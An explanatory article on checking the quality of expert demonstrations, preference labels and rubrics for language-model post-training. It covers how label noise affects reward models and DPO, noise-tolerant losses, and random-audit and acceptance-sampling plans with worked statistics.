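# Quality control of expert demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics when not every item can be reviewed

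## The data being checked and why reviewers cannot read it all

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. A second stage, called post-training, turns it into something people can use. AI developers pay people to produce much of the material for this stage. Some write example answers, others choose between answers a model has generated, and others write the criteria for scoring a model's answers. The industry has many names for these people, including annotator, labeller and AI trainer. Here, "contributor" means any of them, and "reviewer" means a person, usually more senior, who checks a contributor's finished work.

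Quality control means finding out how much of this work is wrong, and if possible which items, before a model trains on it. A developer could pay to have everything done twice when the work was drawing boxes around cars in photographs, but that is harder when one task takes a lawyer a full day.

### Demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics

One question can illustrate demonstrations, preference labels and rubrics. A user tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin and asks whether she can have ibuprofen for her back pain. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely.

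A demonstration is a model answer or worked task that a person writes for a model to imitate. A pharmacist might write that the user should not take the painkiller with warfarin without asking the prescriber, that the combination can cause bleeding, and that paracetamol is usually safer for short-term pain. Demonstrations are used in supervised fine-tuning, in which software shows the model the question and adjusts the model's parameters to make the pharmacist's words more probable, one word or piece of a word at a time. The model learns the answer's tone and length as well as its pharmacology, and it would learn a wrong dose as readily as a correct one.

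A preference label records which of two or more model outputs a person judged better. Suppose answer A warns about bleeding and answer B recommends a tablet or two with food. If the contributor picks A, that choice is the label. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that developers collect such choices because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In many interfaces, contributors rate how strongly they prefer an answer, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, but developers commonly reduce the rating to "A" or "B" before training.

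Those choices train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

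where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers A comes out at 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A label for A widens the gap a little. A label for B pushes the other way, and harder, because the reward model had given that choice only a 27% chance.

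The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, and a score has no absolute meaning. The labels are also relative. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each answer's score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that the current model gives the answer divided by the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives it.

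A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist might award 5 points for stating the bleeding risk, 3 for offering a safer painkiller and 2 for sending the user to the prescriber, and deduct 5 for suggesting that occasional use is harmless. An answer that states the risk and sends the user to the prescriber, but doesn't offer a safer painkiller, earns 7 points out of 10.

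*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows how such a list becomes a training signal. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade, scores each answer against the rubric. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The judge uses the same rubric for every answer the model tries on that question, so one bad criterion distorts many scores.

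### What counts as an error

Of these products, the demonstration is the most likely to have a right answer that somebody can check. If it ends in a number or a program, software can compare the number with the correct answer or run the program. A reviewer can look up the pharmacist's claim about bleeding, but can't look up whether the answer should also have mentioned black stools.

Most preference labels are matters of judgement with no right answer. When a comparison does have one, a developer hardly needs a person to label it. Lambert describes pairs that software can build by itself, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, or two poems of which only one follows an instruction to start every sentence with the letter g.

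Rubrics are even harder to check. An individual criterion can be false, but nothing establishes that a list is complete or that bleeding deserves 5 points rather than 4. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two uses for rubrics in reinforcement learning. In mathematics they supplement automatic checks, for instance by penalising spurious reasoning that a simple right-or-wrong reward would miss. Elsewhere, developers order rubrics because no automatic check exists, which also leaves reviewers without an answer key.

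So a reviewer who would have done an item differently has not necessarily found a mistake. She may have come across any of the following:

- Carelessness. The contributor read two lines of each answer and clicked A.
- An honest mistake beyond the contributor's competence. He read both answers closely and chose B because it was friendlier, not knowing how the drugs interact.
- Deliberate cheating. He pasted the question into another chatbot and submitted what came back.
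- Reasonable disagreement. Two competent pharmacists differ over whether a flat "no" serves the user better than a longer answer with exceptions, and neither is in error.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) sorts annotation problems by where they arise and bases its table of remedies on that sorting. If the contributor did not follow the instructions, the developer can retrain them, give feedback or remove them. If the instructions leave the answer open, the developer should revise the instructions. If the item itself lacks the necessary information, no contributor could have got it right, and the developer should repair or drop it. A further category covers work whose value depends on who did it, as when a project needs nurses and the contributor is not one. The table puts carelessness, incompetence and cheating under one heading, which is too coarse for practical use because feedback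 may correct an honest mistake but mainly teaches a cheat what reviewers look for.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30% of examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of those cases. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 7 or 8 items in every hundred are erroneous, while people legitimately differ on more than 20. This is a rough guess at best, and it misses cases where two contributors agree because they made the same mistake. On these numbers, a developer who threw out every contested item would discard about three legitimate differences for each real error.

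*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes noise in labels to inattention and unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from differences in belief and experience as information worth keeping. The distinction is sound, but a single item rarely shows which cause was at work, though a pattern across many items sometimes does. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels on political text in Setswana, a southern African language in which criticism is often indirect. Contributors confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, and did so steadily from the first batch to the last, as would be expect​ed if the language itself were ambiguous. In batches 5 to 7, overall agreement fell and the confusion spread across every pair of labels. The texts had not become more ambiguous, so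 the paper attributes the fall to "autopilot labelling" and poor scheduling.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how contributors read the answers they were comparing. In that dataset, reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, so disagreement was a poor guide to who had skimmed.

The fourth case occurs even among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging two such verdicts produces a position that neither expert holds.

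### Who makes the data

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually buys this work from a data company, which recruits contractors to do it. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the companies recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026, says that Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. Pay reached $45 an hour for a video editor and $250 for a dermatologist. By August 2026 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lora Kelley. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human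 Contractors to Train AI* that the annualised AI-training revenue of Handshake, once a job site for graduates, has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

Lambert describes the purchase from the buyer's side. The developer and the data company agree on detailed instructions, and the data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a typical preference contract. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches while both sides work out what the instructions mean. Preference data is most useful when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained, so a batch loses value if it waits months for review. Demonstrations stay useful longer because they do not depend on the current model's output.

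Several people handle the work within a project. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who writes instructions for fictional cases in a team of 40. A second team reviews the AI's answers, another adds information, and the project employs hundreds of people. Another contributor often grades the rubrics before the batch goes to the developer.

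Working conditions in these projects affect quality. Longreads, introducing Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which draws on dozens of interviews with such workers, calls the labour low-paid and precarious. One anonymous contributor told the Turkish news site Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, that tasks over the limit went unpaid, and that the workforce tripled while the guidelines kept changing and team leads rarely answered questions. This is one person's account of one project, so it doesn't show how common these conditions are. But less time per task makes carelessness more likely, and a change of guidelines can make work wrong that was correct when it was done. Data companies do monitor their contractors. Mercor requires time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman told the Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that the company had caught some contractors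 using AI to critique AI. The software logs hours and can expose some shortcuts, but a reviewer still has to check whether the pharmacology is right.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

If a project has 100,000 expert tasks and each takes a contributor six hours, production takes 600,000 hours. A reviewer who needs a third of the contributor's time spends two hours on each task, so reviewing every task takes 200,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 100 people at 2,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, review adds $20 million to a production bill of $60 million. To finish the review in the six weeks of Lambert's typical contract, the developer would need more than 800 full-time reviewers and would have to find them among the same lawyers and physicians who are in demand as contributors.

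It is optimistic to assume that reviewing an item takes a third of the time needed to produce it. The assumption suits a long document that takes far longer to write than to read. Reviewing a preference label saves no time, because the reviewer has to read and compare both answers, which is all the contributor did.

Reviewing every task would not produce clean data either. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 tasks are bad, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad tasks but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Then 2,000 bad tasks get through, and 4,500 good tasks, which took experts 27,000 hours, are rejected. Those good tasks make up more than a third of all rejections. The error rates are invented for this example, but no reviewer is perfect, and a developer who wants to know the real rates has to check the reviewers.

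Checking a review takes as long as the review itself, because the second reviewer must also read the task. For a six-hour task, that means another two hours. Three complete layers of review would take 600,000 hours, as many as production. When reviewers disagree, someone has to decide who was right, and for preference labels and rubrics there may be no fact that settles the question.

Developers do review every item when a dataset is small and important enough. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, put all 1,320 of its tasks through automated screening and at least three human reviews each, and experts revised the tasks between rounds. The average was five reviews per task, or about 6,600 in total. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would need 500,000 reviews. If each review took two hours, the reviewing would take a million hours, compared with the 600,000 hours spent writing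 the tasks.

A training project has to accept less review. If the developer sets aside review time equal to a tenth of the production hours, the reviewers have 60,000 hours. They can read 30,000 of the tasks once, and only the contributor will have read each of the other 70,000.

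## What errors in the data do to the trained model

Before choosing an acceptable error rate, a developer needs to know how the remaining errors will affect the model. The 60,000 hours of review in the earlier example would cost $6 million. If a model performs just as well when a tenth of its training tasks are wrong, the developer should spend most of that money on new tasks. If one bad task in fifty makes the model significantly worse, the developer should buy fewer tasks and review a larger share of them.

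Most experiments on this question concern preference labels, because researchers can easily create a wrong label by swapping the winner and the loser. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

### Two experiments from 2024

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its labels as correct by definition. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model labelled pairs of them. The prompts came from two public datasets, one of Reddit posts to summarise and one of conversations with an assistant. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the language model on the resulting data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and counted how often the reward model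 scored the language model's new responses above those it wrote before training.

Below a noise rate of 30%, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The paper's abstract emphasizes the 30-point drop, which applies only to very noisy data. But the paper also cites an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong, so real projects may not be far from the noise rates at which the win rate falls fastest.

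Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets and swapped a growing share of the labels. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the human-preferred answer the higher score. With 30% of labels swapped, the models still kept between 79% and 95% of their full accuracy. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of that would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

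Shen and colleagues also found that as they swapped more labels, the probability the reward model gave to the better answer moved closer to 50%. The model still mostly ranked the answers correctly, but with less confidence.

### Why accuracy can hold up while the model gets worse

Let p be the probability that a careful person prefers answer A to answer B, and let η (the Greek letter eta) be the chance that a label flips. A label for A arises either when the person prefers A and the label survives, or when the person prefers B and the label flips:

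P(label for A) = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

If p is above 50%, the result is also above 50% for any η below 50%. With enough labels, A therefore still scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures. But the result's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so the gap between the two scores also shrinks. The table shows this for the warfarin pair from earlier, where a score gap of 1 meant a 73% preference for A.

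| Noise rate | Share of labels for A | Score gap the reward model learns | Clean labels worth as much as 100,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 52% | 0.09 | 1,000 |

The last column is 100,000 times (1 − 2η)², a rough guide for close pairs with random flips. The formula rests on the standard statistical result that detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many observations. It would explain the bend in Gao's curve. At 20% noise, the data has lost nearly two-thirds of its value, but the developer may still have plenty, whereas going from 40% to 45% removes three-quarters of the little that is left. The formula also fits the stability that Shen and colleagues saw, since they needed only 10% to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF,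 a large public dataset from Anthropic, to reach 95% of full accuracy.

The noise rates in the two experiments aren't quite comparable either. Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by construction, while Shen and colleagues swapped human or model labels, some of which were already wrong. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong to begin with, swapping a random 30% of all the labels brings the true noise rate to 38%.

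In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both accuracy and score gaps on two reward models trained on HH-RLHF, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap halved at a noise rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu then used a language model to write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer that each corrupted reward model scored highest, and rescored it with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as noise rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. Yet even the reward model trained on pure noise gave its top answers higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

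Shen and colleagues were right that the ranking can tolerate a lot of noise, but the finished model still gets worse, as Gao and colleagues reported. A developer who can use only one measure should choose the finished model's performance, because users never see the reward model.

### Random errors and systematic errors

This arithmetic assumes that labelling errors don't favour one kind of answer over another. Suppose that the longer answer is better in half of 100,000 pairs. If 10% of labels flip at random, about 5,000 flips favour the longer answer and 5,000 the shorter, so longer answers still win about 50,000 comparisons. The errors weaken the reward model's training signal about quality, but they don't train it to reward length.

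Now suppose that 10% of labels flip and every flip favours the longer answer, perhaps because hurried contributors mistake length for thoroughness. Longer answers now win 60,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. A reward model whose only input was length would give the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.4 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. The noise rate is the same as before, but the model has learned to favour length in a way that careful people do not.

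More data doesn't remove the bonus for length. With ten times as many labels, the random flips come closer to cancelling out, but the reward model only estimates the bonus more precisely. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward longer answers, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that this stage amplifies a reward model's errors. The warfarin user would get a longer answer, but not necessarily a safer one. A reviewer who audited 1,000 randomly chosen labels would find about 100 errors whether the errors were random or favoured length, and could tell which only by noting the answer each wrong label favoured.

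Systematic errors can also come from software. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, went unnoticed for months after release until people inspected entries by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

Some consistent errors do less damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and measured their average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score was 0.84 without noise, between 0.81 and 0.85 with what the paper calls systematic shift noise, and 0.80 with 25% random noise. The shifts may have had so little effect because a consistent error in the recorded strength of a preference need not change which answer is preferred.

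Studies conflict on whether label errors do more harm when they fall on pairs of similar quality. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on such pairs, and found no significant difference in harm. Wu found a large difference between close pairs and clear ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps made the smaller reward model disagree with the same model trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, against 23% for reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. One likely reason for the conflict is that the correct label was always the more probable one in Gao's experiment, even on a close pair, while Wu reversed every close pair. Contributors who find a comparison difficult probably make errors more like those in Gao's experiment, unless they share a misconception, in which case their errors are more like Wu's.

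### Training losses that tolerate noise

If a developer knows the noise rate, training can correct for it. Rearranging the formula for flipped labels gives

p = (P(label for A) − η) / (1 − 2η)

so if 70% of labels favour A and 10% of labels flip at random, the true preference for A is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80, or 75%. A developer rarely has enough labels on one pair to use this directly, and puts the correction in the loss instead. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The ordinary loss for a preference label is −log q, where q is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. The corrected loss is

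−log(η + (1 − 2η)q)

which compares the label with what the reward model would expect to see after flipping. When q is close to zero, the ordinary loss grows without limit, so one wrong label can pull hard on the scores. With η at 10%, the corrected loss never exceeds 2.3, and its pull fades away on labels that the reward model finds very improbable.

Earlier methods needed to know the noise rate accurately in advance. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes one of them, robust DPO, which builds an unbiased loss from noisy labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss that equals robust DPO's apart from a constant, and proves that, under its assumptions, this loss still finds the right solution if the developer overestimates the noise rate. The paper suggests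 a setting equivalent to assuming 44% noise.

They tested it by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, first at random and then more often when the two answers had similar scores. The table gives results for Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 judged the new answer better than the one from before preference training. In the reward-model rows, the new answer is the one the reward model picks as the best of 20.

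| Training method | 20% swapped at random | 20%, mostly close pairs | 40% swapped at random | 40%, mostly close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 55.5 | 56.8 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Corrected reward model | 61.8 | 59.5 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 68.7 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| Corrected DPO | 81.2 | 77.9 | 73.0 | 68.0 |

The correction helped in every column. Even with 20% of labels swapped, corrected DPO beat ordinary DPO with none swapped, which scored 75.4. Noise on close pairs lowered the corrected methods' scores by two to five points but barely changed those of the ordinary methods.

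This is a good reason to use such a loss, but labels still need checking, because the proof assumes that every pair has one right answer, which a faultless contributor would always choose. Suppose competent pharmacists split 60 to 40 over whether the warfarin user needs a flat "no". A loss set for 44% noise treats the 40% as mistakes and keeps widening the gap in favour of the majority, which turns a legitimate disagreement into near-certainty.

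The correction also works only if wrong labels are the minority for every kind of pair. If most contributors misread a guideline in the same way, the loss treats the few correct labels as noise. Even without a shared mistake, the correction can weaken the effect of useful expert labels. It reduces the influence of any label that contradicts a confident prediction by the reward model, whether the specialist was careless or supplied the knowledge the developer is paying for.

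Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a directional error by swapping labels so that shorter answers tended to win. Once they had swapped 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO, a loss designed to tolerate noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change in the model would reverse, held up better. But on another model and dataset, randomly flipping 20% of the labels cut their method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, from 35.7% to 27.8%. SimPO, a standard method with no special protection against noise, scored 32.1% on the original labels, so in that experiment cleaner labels helped more than the noise-resistant method did.

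### Errors in demonstrations and rubrics

The evidence on demonstrations is thinner and harder to interpret. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. It calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, but also reports that even with 90% correct data, most of the fine-tuned models were less robust and less safe than the original GPT-4o. The second finding suggests that, for robustness and safety, it would often have been better not to fine-tune at all, although the first could be read as permission to tolerate a 10% error rate.

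Strict correctness may matter less in worked reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning paraphrased by a language model can train better than reasoning constructed by hand, even when the paraphrase contains errors. The suggested explanation is that the paraphrase is closer to how the model already writes. This is some reason to tolerate an error in an intermediate step, but it is little evidence about the effect of a wrong dose in the final answer. Random errors in preference labels cancel out because many labels measure the same quality, but if only one demonstration in the dataset covers a rare drug interaction, no other demonstration can offset an error in it.

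For rubrics, the case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Suppose the pharmacist's rubric mistakenly gives 3 points for advising the user to take ibuprofen with food, instead of for offering a safer painkiller. An answer that warns of bleeding, refers the user to the prescriber and suggests paracetamol earns 7 points. The same answer with the food advice in place of paracetamol earns 10. The error is systematic within that question because the rubric gives the worse answer the higher score every time the model tries it.

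Some rubric errors do no harm. Training compares answers to the same question, so a mistaken criterion that every answer meets adds the same points to all of them and doesn't affect the comparison. Errors in different rubrics can also cancel out, as when one pharmacist's rubric is too generous to long answers and another's is too harsh. They won't cancel out if both pharmacists started from the same faulty template, so a developer should review a shared template before anyone writes a rubric from it.

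## Reviewing a random sample

In a random audit, people review items drawn at random from a batch. A developer can use the results to estimate the batch's error rate, or only to decide whether to accept the batch or send it back. Deciding usually requires reviewing fewer items, because the developer doesn't need to know whether the error rate is 12% or 15% if either would be too high. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) explains the statistics for both uses.

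Both depend on choosing the items at random. A reviewer who picks whatever looks suspicious will find more errors than the batch average, and one who reads the first hundred items delivered will mostly see the work of the fastest contributors. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych give an example in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023). Researchers who examined a small, biased sample of TACRED, a public dataset for training software to recognise relations described in text, put its error rate at about 50%. Another team later inspected every item and found an error rate of 23.9%.

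### Estimating the error rate

If reviewers read 60 items and find nothing wrong, the batch may still contain many errors. If 4.9% of the batch were wrong, each item drawn would have a 95.1% chance of being correct, and the chance of 60 correct items in a row would be 0.951 to the power of 60, or about 5%. The developer can therefore rule out error rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3% or 4%. A quick way to get nearly the same limit is to divide three by the number of items reviewed.

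This calculation treats the draws as independent, as if a reviewer could draw the same item twice. In practice nobody reads an item twice, so every correct item that leaves the pile makes the errors slightly more common in what remains. The hypergeometric distribution allows for this. If a batch of N items contains D errors and reviewers read n items, then

P(k errors in the audit) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

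where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples that contain exactly k errors, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. For a batch of 1,000 with 50 errors, the formula gives a 4.2% chance that 60 draws miss every error. The binomial distribution, which treats the draws as independent, gives 4.6%. Klie and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric version unless the sample is less than a tenth of the batch.

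Most audits find errors, and the developer then needs a range around the measured error rate. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If 3 of 60 items are wrong, the estimate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%, so the batch could be very good or very bad. If the true error rate were 13.9%, an audit of 60 items would find three or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.0%, an audit would find three or more only 2.5% of the time. Over many audits, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

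The formula in most introductory textbooks is simpler, but it breaks down when errors are rare. It puts the margin at 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of errors found, so a clean audit of 60 items would give an error rate of zero, plus or minus zero. It is still handy for planning. Rearranged, it gives the number of items needed for a margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 items. The exact method required between 443 and 501 items for the same precision on the two datasets that Klie and colleagues used. Reviewing 456 items at two hours each takes 912 hours. Narrowing the margin to one point requires four times as many items, about 1,825.

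The number of items to review hardly depends on the size of the batch once the batch is much larger than the sample. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) starts with 34 items for a batch of 401 to 10,000, and with 52 for a batch of more than 100,000. A developer who always audits 5% of a batch will therefore review too few items from a small batch and more than necessary from a very large one.

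In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych found that 18% of the 298 papers that used human annotators reported an error rate. The median audit covered 200 items, and they found no paper that gave a statistical reason for its sample size. For a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 2.75 percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues recommend reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

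### Deciding whether to accept a batch

In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, the buyer reads n items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than c of them are wrong. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces the best-known tables for choosing n and c to the American military in the Second World War.

To choose n and c, the developer first settles four numbers:

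- the acceptable error rate, p_a, at which a batch should normally pass
- the unacceptable error rate, p_r, at which it should normally fail
- the risk, α, of rejecting a batch whose error rate is p_a
- the risk, β, of accepting a batch whose error rate is p_r

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a statistics text, gives 5% and 10% as the customary values of α and β. If X is the number of errors in the audit, the plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

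P(X ≤ c when the error rate is p_a) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c when the error rate is p_r) ≤ β

Reading more items makes it easier to catch a bad batch, but it also makes a good batch more likely to exceed the error limit. The search starts with a limit of zero errors. It finds the maximum sample size at which a good batch would pass at least 95% of the time, and the minimum at which a bad batch would pass no more than 10% of the time. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, no sample size meets both conditions at that limit, so the search raises the limit by one and tries again. The table shows the search for an acceptable error rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 8%, using the binomial distribution.

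| Errors allowed (c) | Largest sample that is fair to a 2% batch | Smallest sample that is strict enough on an 8% batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 28 |
| 1 | 18 | 48 |
| 2 | 41 | 65 |
| 3 | 69 | 82 |
| 4 | 99 | 98 |

With four errors allowed, a sample of 98 or 99 satisfies both requirements, so the plan is to read 98 items and accept the batch if at most 4 are wrong. Reading 98 items instead of 28 keeps good batches from being rejected too often. A developer who read 28 items and rejected the batch at the first error would catch bad batches just as reliably, but would also reject 43% of batches with a 2% error rate.

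The plan gives no guarantee for batches with error rates between 2% and 8%. A batch with a 5% error rate passes about 45% of the time, so a developer who cares about the difference between 4% and 6% has to set the two rates closer together and review more items.

The 10% risk is the chance that a batch with an 8% error rate will pass. The chance that an accepted batch is bad can be much higher. Suppose that 80 of 100 batches have an 8% error rate and 20 have a 2% error rate. The developer will accept about 8 of the bad batches and 19 of the good ones, so about 30% of the accepted batches are bad. If every batch instead has a 5% error rate, because the same people make random mistakes at the same rate each week, the developer will reject about half of the batches even though their unread items are no worse than those in the accepted batches.

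*Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a policy for rejected batches of reading every remaining item and replacing the bad ones. With the 98-item plan and batches of 1,000, reviewers would read an average of 141 items per batch at a 2% error rate and 910 at 8%. Few developers could afford that for expert work, so the contract should specify who pays to repair a rejected batch.

### Stopping early

Reviewers can often tell that a batch is very good or very bad before they finish the sample, so double sampling splits the audit into two stages. The University of York's *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* includes a plan that suits the 2% and 8% rates. Reviewers read 65 items and accept the batch if they find at most 2 errors, or reject it if they find 7 or more. If they find 3 to 6, they read another 130 items and accept the batch only if the two samples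 contain at most 6 errors in total.

The risks are nearly the same as with 98 items, and the average number of items reviewed falls to about 84 for a batch with a 2% error rate. For a batch with an 8% error rate, the average rises to about 148 if reviewers always finish the second group. The batch fails at the seventh error, though, so they can stop there, which lowers the average to about 84.

Sequential sampling goes further and checks after every item whether to stop. It keeps a score of how many times more likely the results so far are in a batch with an 8% error rate than in one with a 2% error rate. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 4, because an error is four times as likely in the 8% batch, and each correct item multiplies it by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. The developer rejects the batch if the score reaches 18, which is (1 − β)/α, and accepts it if the score falls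 to 0.105, which is β/(1 − α). Thirty-six correct items in a row are enough to accept the batch, and three errors in the first 23 items are enough to reject it.

The average audit takes about 58 items for a batch with 2% errors and 45 for one with 8%, by the standard approximation. For error rates in between, the average rises to about 74, and individual audits can run much longer. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers who reach the sample size of the ordinary single-sample plan without a decision stop and apply that plan's error limit. ISO (2006), the international standards body, states that sequential plans have the smallest average sample size of any plans with similar statistical properties.

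For batches of 1,000, Klie and colleagues calculated that capped sequential sampling, the version of acceptance sampling that saves the most, can need up to 50% fewer inspections than a confidence interval. They also ran each plan 1,000 times on two public datasets with known errors, CoNLL 2003 (news sentences with the names marked) and IMDB (film reviews labelled as positive or negative). The table gives the average number of items read under their more relaxed settings, with error rates of 2% and 5%, a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 20% risk of accepting a bad one.

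| Method | CoNLL 2003 (6.4% wrong) | IMDB (2.0% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval of ±2 points, planned for a 5% error rate | 443 | 501 |
| Confidence interval of ±2 points, planned for a 2% error rate | 288 | 260 |
| Single sample | 278 | 305 |
| Double sample, stopping early | 185 | 348 |
| Sequential with a cap | 98 | 155 |

On CoNLL, a single sample required almost as much reading as an interval planned for a 2% error rate, and on IMDB it required more. Sequential sampling required much less on both. These results come from calculation and simulation, and Klie and colleagues acknowledge that the methods still need to be tried in live annotation projects.

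Stopping early makes the audit less useful for anything beyond deciding whether to accept the batch. After 36 correct items, the developer can accept it but can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its error rate is below 8%. Reviewing one item at a time is also slow when each review takes two hours and several reviewers are free. A sensible compromise is to always finish a first group of 50 or 60 items, which gives a rough estimate of the error rate, and to stop early only after that.

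*Attribute Sampling Plans* also describes schemes for a steady stream of batches. In one, reviewers read 20 items and normally allow one error, but after a rejected batch they allow none until a batch passes. These schemes work by putting pressure on a supplier over many deliveries, so they have little time to take effect in a preference contract with six weekly batches.

### Errors concentrated in a few contributors

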